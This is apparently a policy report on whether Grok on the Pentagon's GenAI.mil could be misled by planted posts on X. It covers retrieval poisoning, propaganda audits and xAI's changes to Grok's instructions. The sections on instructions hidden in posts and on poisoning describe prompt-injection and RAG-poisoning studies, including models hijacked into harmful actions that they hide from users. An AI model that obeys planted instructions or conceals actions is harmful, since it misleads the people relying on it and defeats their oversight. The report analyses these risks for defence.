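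The millions of genuine texts gave little protection because a model reads only the few that its search ranks highest. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when, among the texts the model reads, the planted ones outnumber those with the correct answer. The paper proposes an attack whose planted text also affects related questions, so an adversary might not have to guess the exact wording of a user's question.

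Anyone can post on X within seconds, whereas an adversary who plants text in Wikipedia has to get past its editors. But other users can reply to a false post and X can remove it, while the researchers' test databases had no other users to notice the planted text.

Zou and colleagues tried several defences, including rewording the question and flagging statistically odd text, and found them insufficient. Researchers have since proposed many more. *GuardRAG* (2026) screens for planted texts, and *TRIS* (2026) does so in three layers. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) cites another method, which looks for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activity. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that re-ranking the texts after the first search helps but does not stop a strong attack.

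Screening is most useful when a suspicious text can be compared with something reliable. At Port Selka, the false report of a missile came first, so a filter would have had nothing to compare it with.

### Instructions hidden in posts

Prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's request from the posts it has looked up. It could do more harm than a false answer by making the model hide important information. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested one scenario in which a planted email made an AI assistant hide an urgent message and leave it out of an otherwise normal-looking summary. At Port Selka, the equivalent would be an answer that omitted the fire service's post without saying so.

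Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in this way. An attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Grok 4 was among the more resistant models when the researchers tried a set of proven attacks on all of them. It did worse than the Claude models and about as well as OpenAI's. Real attackers would have a harder time than the competitors, who could see the conversation they were attacking, but an adversary on X can keep trying for months.

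xAI's own figure for a later model is much worse. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded at a rate of 0.33, or one in three. This does not show that Grok became easier to hijack, since the competition's rate includes every failed attempt by beginners and AgentDojo uses a fixed set of tasks. It does show that the model alone is not a sufficient defence.

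xAI's card gives only a single score, which also doesn't show how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts. Of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, only Anthropic had published results for repeated attempts by mid-2026, according to a VentureBeat comparison.

Researchers have found such weaknesses in the public version of Grok more than once. In December 2024, a security researcher wrote in Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that xAI lagged behind its competitors in security and in responding to reports. A separate team found that malicious instructions could make Grok leak users' chats and other personal information, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). The team told xAI in June 2026, but the attack still worked on 20 August, eleven days before Grok went live on GenAI.mil. The government version may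 have had protections that the public one lacked.

Hidden instructions already appear on the web, but few seem to be in social media posts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed cases from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive. Website operators placed 80.6% of them, often to disrupt or identify AI programs that visit their pages. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from users' comments and posts. The archive probably contains little of X's content, so the true number on X could be higher.

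Most of these instructions don't work. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact, which presumably made it easier to tell the page's content from a request. Whoever connects Grok to X could similarly mark where each post begins and ends. They could also prevent Grok from sending messages or opening files while it reads posts, to limit the damage if a planted instruction works.

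An adversary who only wants an analyst to believe something false may do better to plant a false report than a hidden instruction. Zou and colleagues point out that software can detect injected instructions quite reliably, but a false report of a missile strike contains no instruction to detect.

### Audits of Russian propaganda in chatbots

The Pravda network is the best-known large-scale attempt to influence chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network published false claims to affect AI models' answers rather than to reach human readers. The ten leading chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers.

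Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok-2, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers they collected, 5% supported a false claim. For Grok-2 in Switzerland the figure was 3.8%, or two answers out of 52. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

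The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 answers, nearly all of them to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists, and argue that the citations are not evidence of successful manipulation. The distinction may not matter much to the Pentagon, because there is little reliable information about many of the places that interest military analysts, and an adversary can publish its own claims about them.

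*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, describes how ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek answered 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Such citations can be appropriate, since an analyst who asks for Moscow's position needs Russian sources, but they are a problem when the answer does not identify the outlet as state-controlled.

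Propaganda can also reach a model through Wikipedia, whose contributors have regularly cited Pravda sites as sources, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. A model that cites one of these Wikipedia articles appears to be using a respectable source, and a block on Pravda's own sites would not catch the citation.

Figures for Grok alone are scarce and inconsistent. Notebookcheck reported that in an August 2025 NewsGuard audit, which covered false claims in the news generally, Grok gave wrong answers 33% of the time, compared with 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini and 40% for ChatGPT. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that in a study by the company Forum AI, Grok made at least one factual error in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, the highest rate among four chatbots. All four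 routinely relied on foreign state-owned media.

Later audits of several chatbots had mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that eleven chatbots, including Grok, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) was more encouraging. With NewsGuard, NPR wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and put them to six chatbots, including Grok. On average, the chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they were less likely than a page of ordinary search results to leave it unchallenged.

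One of NPR's questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected the premise. However, the shelling happened in June and the researchers asked in mid-July, so the models had plenty of accurate reporting to find. NPR's questions were also all in English. When NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots on false pro-China claims, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and more often in Mandarin, because state-sponsored content heavily influences Mandarin-language websites. A military linguist who asks in the language of the country concerned may get worse answers than these English tests suggest.

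### Automated accounts on X

The Pravda network consists of websites, but states also spread false stories on social media. All 15 of the stories in NPR's test had appeared on both. AFP found that state-run campaigns on X operated alongside people posting fakes for money during the war with Iran, so it can be hard to tell who planted a particular post.

AI has made it cheaper to run many accounts that seem independent. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited centre on strategic communications, describes systems that invent people, write their posts and adjust the campaign to suit what attracts attention. Some of the invented people disagree with one another, which makes the conversation look natural. In the study's main example, a health campaign on X and other networks reached more than 85,000 people in seven days.

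That number warrants caution because the study does not make clear whether the campaign was real or simulated. The study gives better evidence that commercial models can write such material. In its tests, adversarial prompts got Grok-4-Fast to produce misinformation 34.25% of the time, compared with 5.75% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 71.25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates measure how readily the models write falsehoods when prompted, not how easily planted posts mislead them.

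Networks of fake accounts would be a particular problem for a model that judges a claim by how many accounts report it. At Port Selka, Grok could mistake a news aggregator's copy of a false post for a second witness. An adversary could create a dozen false witnesses, each with different wording and a plausible history, and an analyst who opened all twelve posts might still believe them. There is no evidence that anyone is running such a campaign against military users of Grok, though a successful one would be designed to leave none.

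### The government reviewers' finding

The most specific public claim that Grok is unusually vulnerable comes from a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report. People who had reviewed Grok for use in government told the newspaper that recent testing showed it was "more susceptible than other models" to data poisoning. The report describes data poisoning as manipulated, biased or inaccurate data that "corrupts the underlying data sets".

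That wording fits poisoned training data best, and could also describe a stored copy of posts. But the newspaper's explanation may be imprecise, because it is hard to see how government reviewers would have tested Grok's training. They would have needed to train or further train versions of Grok and its rivals on planted text, as Souly and colleagues did with other models, and for Grok that would probably have required xAI's cooperation. It would have been far easier to give the finished models false documents and compare how often they repeated the contents. If the reviewers did this, their finding is about material that Grok looks up, and it would apply directly to posts on X.

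The report does not describe the test, name the version of Grok or the models that did better, give the size of the difference, or mention whether Grok was searching X at the time. The reviewers are anonymous. They spoke at least six months before Grok went live on GenAI.mil, so xAI may have replaced the model or fixed the weakness since then.

Senator Warren's office treated the finding as evidence that Grok was more at risk of cyberattacks by US adversaries. That goes beyond the Journal's wording, which also covers data that is biased or inaccurate by accident.

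According to the same report, Pentagon officials had earlier complained that Grok's training data was hard to trace and that xAI had not tried hard enough to find weaknesses by attacking its own product. Both complaints make the finding more plausible. A company that can't trace its sources will struggle to remove planted ones. But Grok did not do unusually badly in the public tests. It resisted injected instructions better than most models in the competition, and its 33% in NewsGuard's audit was in the middle of the range. None of these tests measured quite what the reviewers said they had measured, so the claim is a good reason for the Pentagon to test the version on GenAI.mil and publish the results, but not a reason to assume that version would do badly.

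### Guessing the question and outranking the truth

Misleading the model with planted posts may be harder on X than in a laboratory, because the adversary has to guess what an analyst will ask and then get the planted posts ranked above the genuine ones.

An adversary can often guess what people will ask. One who causes an explosion near a port knows that people will ask what caused it, and can prepare false posts in advance. A rare place name helps the adversary further, because almost any search about the incident will include the name and few older posts will compete with the false ones. Questions that depend on private information, such as whether a delay at one supplier will affect a particular repair schedule, are much harder to anticipate.

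Whether planted posts outrank genuine ones depends mostly on how many genuine posts there are. Suppose an adversary publishes 20 posts about Port Selka, and Grok reads ten posts chosen at random from those that match its search. If witnesses have written only five posts, Grok will read about eight planted posts and two genuine ones. If there are 5,000 genuine posts a day later, only about 4% of its searches will turn up any planted posts.

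An adversary can exploit the way X ranks posts. If Grok sorts by "Latest", the adversary can keep posting to stay near the top of the results, and if it sorts by "Top", a network of false accounts can like and share its own posts. But on a major story, those accounts would have to compete with news organisations that have millions of followers, and Grok would probably also find professional reports through web search. False posts about a capital city covered by the world's press should therefore have much less effect than false posts about a village with no reporters.

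Restricting searches to trusted accounts would exclude most planted posts, but also witnesses such as the dock worker at Port Selka. A less restrictive precaution is to have Grok state how old its evidence is and how many of its sources it can trace to someone at the scene. If an answer is based on twelve accounts that all began posting about the port 20 minutes ago, an officer should probably wait an hour if they can.

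## One owner for the network and the model

An adversary who plants posts has to guess what an analyst will ask and get those posts ranked above genuine ones. SpaceX owns both X and Grok, so it would not need to do either. It could change which posts X shows, what Grok looks up, or what Grok does with the results. Someone at xAI slanted Grok's instructions at least twice in 2025, both times on subjects close to Musk. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to the version on GenAI.mil.

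| Point of control | What SpaceX could do | Would a user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | promote, hide or remove posts before Grok searches | hardly ever, since a missing post leaves no trace in the answer |
| Training data | select or rewrite the text Grok learns from | only by comparing many answers with those of other models |
| Search | make Grok favour particular accounts | yes, if the site displays the queries and sources |
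| Instructions | tell Grok to distrust or ignore certain sources | only if xAI publishes the instructions or Grok reveals them |

SpaceX also sells satellite services to the Pentagon. At the launch, the Department of War suggested that staff who buy equipment could use Grok for market research. If they asked Grok to compare suppliers of satellite communications, they would be using SpaceX's own product to compare SpaceX with its competitors. Nobody has reported that Grok favours SpaceX in such comparisons, and the Pentagon could check by asking Gemini the same questions.

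### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who "thought it would help". Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

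On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk had promoted, in answers on X about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions had directed it "to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to IT-Online. The change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not say who made it. xAI restored the old instructions, promised to publish them from then on, tightened its reviews and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

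In both cases, someone deliberately wrote an instruction to push Grok's answers one way. Neither change proves that Musk ordered it. Users noticed the May change quickly because Grok discussed South Africa even when someone asked about a picture of a dog. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

The May change may also have affected Grok's answers on other subjects. A day later Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect of the change, because the new instructions reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general.

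Publishing the instructions only helps if the published set is complete. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that July was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so it could fall behind. xAI publishes instructions for its consumer chatbot and the bot on X, but lists none for government customers. The Pentagon may have its own copy, which it could check after every update.

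An expert told Fortune (2025) that changing a model's instructions alters its behaviour quickly, without a full update. Any test of Grok could therefore be out of date the next day unless the Pentagon controls when changes take effect.

xAI may also have other ways to steer Grok. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, as it had before February, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had adjusted the model itself. An ordinary update could have had the same effect. Asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

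### Searches for Musk's opinion

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that Grok also looked up Musk's views when asked whether to colonise Mars, a subject in which SpaceX has a business interest.

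This slant was probably accidental. Grok's instructions called for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that the model had learned who owned xAI and looked up the owner's opinions when asked for its own.

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, as Willison reported. Two days earlier the company had said that it was also working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

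The effect depended on the wording. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long answer with arguments from both sides. It also didn't consult Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. An officer who asked what caused the explosion at Port Selka would probably have got an answer that didn't draw on Musk's views, but one who asked "Do you think Ukraine can hold this town?" might have got one that did. Grok displayed its searches, which is how users noticed it consulting Musk's views. If the version on GenAI.mil hides its searches, staff would see only the answer.

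### Musk's plans for the training data

In June 2025 Musk said xAI would use a new version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data had learned "far too much garbage", according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). Czopek found that replies to his request that month for "divisive facts" included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

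Musk openly planned to change what Grok learned, although he saw this as correcting errors. Whether xAI carried out the plan is unknown, and the company did not immediately respond to Axios. Grok 4 came out 18 days after Musk's request, leaving very little time to rewrite a large body of text and train on it. The system card for the later Grok 4.20 lists data that xAI generated itself, which could include rewritten text, but many developers train on generated data for ordinary reasons.

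Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter in 2022, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that xAI might well try. A company can instead reward the answers it prefers later in training. Outsiders would find either method harder to detect than a strange instruction, because there is no single sentence to find.

### How X ranks posts

X has published more about its ranking than xAI has about its training data. PPC Land (2026) reported that Musk promised in January 2026 to release, every four weeks, the code behind the "For You" feed, which selects posts for each user. The notes that X (2026) published with an update in May describe a model based on Grok that predicts how likely a user is to take actions such as liking, replying to, sharing or reporting each post. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to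 get the post's score.

The notes do not give the weights, and a small change in them could matter a lot. If a reply counted 20 times as much as a like, a post that started an argument could outrank one that more people liked.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 13 places where the previous year's code depended on models, lists or settings that X had not released, including the values of 30 ranking weights. The code also allowed Grok to label posts, and filters could then remove those labelled as spam, adult, gore or violent. X did not publish its definitions of these categories. The violence filter was off by default, but if turned on, it could hide genuine footage of a missile strike that an analyst might be looking for.

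Grok could also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release to contradict that. But outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the For You feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Compared with the chronological feed, For You was about 20% more likely to show conservative posts and 3% more likely to show liberal ones. It showed posts from news organisations 58% less often. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to For You were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed.

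Musk may not have caused this slant. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, six years before Musk bought the network. Ranking posts by how much reaction they provoke could produce the same slant without anyone intending it. X has changed its system since 2023.

All of this concerns the feed, but Grok uses X's search. The feed could still affect search results indirectly. If "Top" results favour popular posts, and the feed makes activists more popular than news organisations, Grok would be more likely to read the activists' posts.

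### Does Google have the same power?

Google also owns both a model on GenAI.mil and the search behind it, and it has a Pentagon agreement for classified networks. It could make Gemini favour some pages over others. Google has also been embarrassed by its AI, which produced pictures of Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis. The company had apparently tried to correct for a lack of diversity in the training images, and presumably did not intend these results.

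Google and xAI have much the same opportunity to slant what an analyst sees. But Google Search mostly leads to other people's websites, so an analyst who suspects that it has left something out can try another search engine. Posts on X are on the company's own site, and few outside companies can search all of them. There is also more reason to worry that someone at xAI will use the opportunity, because Musk publicly complains about Grok's answers and promises to change them, and xAI has twice had to remove political instructions that it says it never approved.

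### What a search gives away

Searching X could also reveal what the military is interested in. Willison recorded a search for Musk's posts in readable form, including the account name and four search terms. Suppose 50 officers at one headquarters searched X for "Port Selka pier depth" on the same morning. Anyone with the logs could guess that something was planned at the port, even if no single query contained a secret.

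In their February 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Ossoff, the six senators asked whether X or any third party would have access to Grok's prompts, outputs and logs. They also asked how the department would handle the risk that SpaceX, a defence contractor, might gain that access. A Pentagon buyer's prompts could show SpaceX which of its rivals the department preferred and why. The senators asked for a reply by 2 March, but none appears to be public.

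The IL5 rules address only part of this. The Pentagon can block or record a query at its internet access points, but if it lets the query through, X has to read it to answer it.

SpaceXSI advertises audit logging, access controls and "data residency options" to government customers. An audit log helps to investigate a leak, but it also records what people asked, so it matters who keeps it. Data residency is about where data is stored and does not determine who can read it. The launch announcement did not specify who keeps the logs on GenAI.mil, for how long, or whether the company may train on them. The contract may cover these points, but its terms do not appear to be public.

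xAI's record with other customers is not reassuring. In July 2026, almost seven weeks before Grok joined GenAI.mil, users discovered that xAI's coding tool could upload the whole directory they ran it in to the company's cloud storage. One reported losing control of personal documents and a password database this way, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete everything it had uploaded. The tool was a commercial product, and the controls on an IL5 network should make a similar upload much harder.

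### The Pentagon's answer: several suppliers

The Pentagon's main answer to worries about any one company is that it uses several, as an official told Vincent at the launch. The department said in its announcement that adding Grok would help in "eliminating vendor lock", where a customer can't practically change supplier.

This is a good answer to the worry about dependence. If Grok became unreliable or too expensive, staff could move to Gemini or ChatGPT the same day. The department has also shown it will drop a supplier. In early 2026 it ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems, though that dispute was about contract terms, not slanted answers.

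But in a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called xAI's Colossus 2 data centre "vital" to missions including targeting and intelligence, Fields reported. Unless Stanley was exaggerating to help the government's case, Grok would be much harder to replace on the classified networks than on GenAI.mil.

Having several suppliers is less useful against slanted answers, because someone has to notice the slant before anyone can switch. Comparing Grok with Gemini would help, but a busy officer with a plausible answer has little reason to ask a second model. Having several suppliers also doesn't hide military queries, since SpaceX can still see any search that Grok sends to X. And X's posts have no competing supplier. Even Dataminr, which already sends the Pentagon alerts, buys them from X.

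## From a chatbot's answer to a commander's decision

A false post harms the Pentagon only if someone acts on it. Several people usually handle a chatbot's answer before it reaches a commander's order, and any of them could catch the mistake. The fifth premise of the contamination argument is that staff will rely on the answers and fail to catch the errors.

### A false report passes through a staff

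Suppose that Grok on GenAI.mil can search X, which the Pentagon has not confirmed, and that the officer asking about Port Selka works in supply. A ship carrying spare parts is due there the next morning. The false missile report could reach the commander like this:

| Time | What someone writes | Check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | Grok's answer: "Multiple accounts report a missile strike on a fuel depot at Port Selka" | the officer opens the posts | the site shows no links, or the officer takes the news aggregator's copy for a second witness |
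| 15:00 | the officer's briefing: "A missile hit the fuel depot at Port Selka" | a supervisor asks for the source | the sentence sounds certain, and nothing shows that it came from a chatbot |
| 15:45 | a second headquarters' report, citing the briefing: "Port Selka has lost its fuel depot" | the author asks where the briefing got the claim | another headquarters seems a good enough source |
| 16:15 | an updated briefing: "A second headquarters confirms the strike" | someone traces both reports to their origin | two documents from two offices look independent |
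| 17:00 | the commander's order: send the ship to another port, two days away | someone telephones the port or looks at a satellite picture | nobody sees a need to check a confirmed report |

The 15:00 briefing does the most damage because it turns "accounts report" into a plain statement and drops any link to the posts. Later readers can assess the headquarters that wrote the briefing but not the posts behind it. At 16:15, the claim comes back to its author by another route and looks like independent confirmation. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and they had the problem long before chatbots.

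Four checks before the order may not be much better than one. Using invented figures, if each check caught half of the false claims that reached it, only one in 16 would get to the commander. But if the first officer caught half and the other three people, with no links to open, each caught one in ten, 36% would get through (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). It therefore matters a lot whether the first officer keeps the links.

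Only the first step needs a chatbot, but Grok could also help to correct the mistake. Asking it the question again just before the decision would take a minute and might well expose the error, because the fire service would probably have posted more by 17:00.

Commanders can also ask a chatbot directly. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), an article by the retired Army helicopter pilot Crispin Burke, quotes Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, as saying "Chat and I are really close lately". Taylor spoke of using the technology to predict supply shortages and make personal decisions. Burke worries that a flattering chatbot gives senior leaders a "yes man", and cites an Army War College study that found such leaders less willing than the general population to seek out opposing views. Asking directly avoids the risk that staff will rewrite a rumour as fact, but it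 also means they cannot question the rumour before it reaches the commander.

### What staff use GenAI.mil for

Most known uses of GenAI.mil have little to do with current events. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), users describe using it for award nominations, emails, performance reviews and orders. A false post about an explosion is very unlikely to affect a document like a performance review. An infantry corporal used the platform to draft standard procedures for his company and said they covered things he hadn't thought of. A reservist got 60-day training plans that were usable but lacked the proper military terms.

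A person familiar with OpenAI's work similarly described most military work as unclassified, routine and heavy on documents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

The average user doesn't use GenAI.mil much. *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026), the Pentagon technology chief's written testimony to a House subcommittee in May, reports that 1.4 million people had written 65 million prompts in five months. That is about 46 prompts each, or two a week. Some people must use it far more, and the average doesn't show whether they use it for briefings or trivial emails.

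Some of the work goes beyond clerical tasks. Hegseth's launch memo offered the site for research as well as writing, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). In *Written Statement for the Record of Mr. Cameron Stanley*, Stanley (2026) told the same subcommittee that the department had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, which are assistants that carry out a particular kind of task. He said some give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". A wrong answer there could affect an operation, though the error would more likely come from a legal text than a post on X.

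The XVIII Airborne Corps, a large Army headquarters, has used GenAI.mil for work much closer to command. Its staff produced a complete operations order, the document that tells units what to do, for an exercise set in Southern Command's region, which covers most of Latin America. Michael testified that such an order runs to more than 2,000 pages and that in the past it took a team of technical writers six to nine months. Nine writers using GenAI.mil finished in six weeks.

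If the new order was about as long as the old ones, each writer had to produce and check seven or eight pages per working day, which is slow enough for people to read what they are approving. But Michael gave no error figures and did not say whether experienced officers thought the order was as good as one written the old way. An Army War College publication, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, warns that early claims of war-winning effects are likely to mislead unless they come with a sober study of what the technology changes.

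The example is also poor evidence about contamination from X. Grok had not yet joined the site, so the writers presumably used Gemini. An exercise's scenario is largely invented, so a false report from the real world matters little. An order for a real operation would depend on facts about ports, roads and enemy forces, and an error could be hard to spot in 2,000 pages.

### The rollout and the rules on checking

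Many staff first heard of GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, when a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their computers. DefenseScoop reported that people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether an adversary had hacked them. Hegseth ordered everyone to start using the site immediately, but sources said that, apart from a ban on uploading personal data, the Pentagon had not yet released comprehensive guidance or formal training.

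A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he would not use the platform until someone explained which tasks it was for. The corporal who wrote the procedures stressed that users must fact-check the model's output. These reactions are some evidence that military staff don't believe everything a chatbot tells them, though they come from a handful of people who chose to speak to a reporter.

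A defence official gave DefenseScoop a warning about Google's Gemini much like the one about X. The official said Gemini appeared to draw on stored web pages by default, which was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context" and could "contaminate or degrade" its answers. Users could turn this off, but nobody had taught them to look for the setting or explained why it mattered.

The official's remedy makes sense for someone summarising an uploaded regulation, where outside pages can only get in the way. It would work badly for questions about the news, since Grok 4 made far more errors without search in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. No default setting suits both tasks, so staff need to know when to search.

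Training has lagged behind use. Stanley testified in May that there were 1.2 million users, slightly fewer than Michael's figure, and that more than 30,000 people had been trained. That is about one in 40, although the individual services also run their own courses. Pentagon officials have spoken of pushing past staff's uncertainty about how they could use AI: "we just blew through that", according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*.

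The U.S. Marine Corps has published some of the clearest rules. Its servicewide January notice, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), warns that generative AI tools may produce "inaccurate, biased, or incomplete information". It makes users responsible for verifying any output they use officially, and accountable for the result.

In May the Marines added a compulsory AI course, which all active and reserve Marines must finish by 31 December 2026, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026). The one-time course takes about 45 minutes and emphasises "awareness rather than technical expertise". Its stated goal is to make Marines want to keep experimenting with AI to work faster. That is reasonable for an introduction, but 45 minutes is too short to teach someone to trace a rumour to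 its source.

*Practical SI Use for Marines*, Semper Admin's guide to applying these rules, tells Marines to check every fact, number and citation against an authoritative source and to compare different tools on difficult tasks ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term). It also advises against using AI for urgent, high-stakes tasks when there is no capacity to verify the answer, which was roughly the supply officer's position at Port Selka. But the guide also recommends web search for current information, so a Marine could follow that advice and overlook the warning.

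If the 15:00 briefing had carried a label, the second headquarters would have known that the missile claim came from a chatbot. According to Semper Admin, Marines must label images and video altered with AI but have no formal duty to label written products. Marine Corps University is less strict about labels than about original analysis, and prohibits its staff and students from using AI text in place of their own analysis. An Air University article, *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, argues that the Air Force should require a disclosure statement. It cites the Naval Postgraduate School, whose writers state which tool they used, why and how.

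Records could help after a mistake. A military memo, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (August 2025), requires those who run AI systems to keep prompts and answers as traceable official records. If GenAI.mil does this, an investigator could find the 14:32 answer and see where the missile came from, but by then the ship would already be heading to the wrong port.

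### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, Patriot missile units killed three people in two accidents, partly because the system misidentified aircraft and crews habitually left it on its automatic settings, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

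Horowitz and Kahn tested the bias on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then got advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

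Reliance on AI was somewhat lower among people who knew very little about it, peaked among those with about average knowledge and experience, and then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people confident in AI before they have learned its limits. If that is right, a short introductory course could make some cautious beginners trust AI too much. But the study didn't test any course, and its participants answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

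Other effects were small. Harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about three percentage points, and describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised it by less than two. People who had done better during practice switched a little less.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

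| | West Point cadets | Young, university-educated public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Score for knowledge and experience of AI (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The cadets changed their answers less often. They were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

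A simpler explanation is possible. The public got 52% right in practice, barely better than a coin toss, so it made sense for them to take advice, while the cadets were good at the task and needed less help. Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often correct. The result is encouraging, but it may show only that people are harder to mislead about subjects they know.

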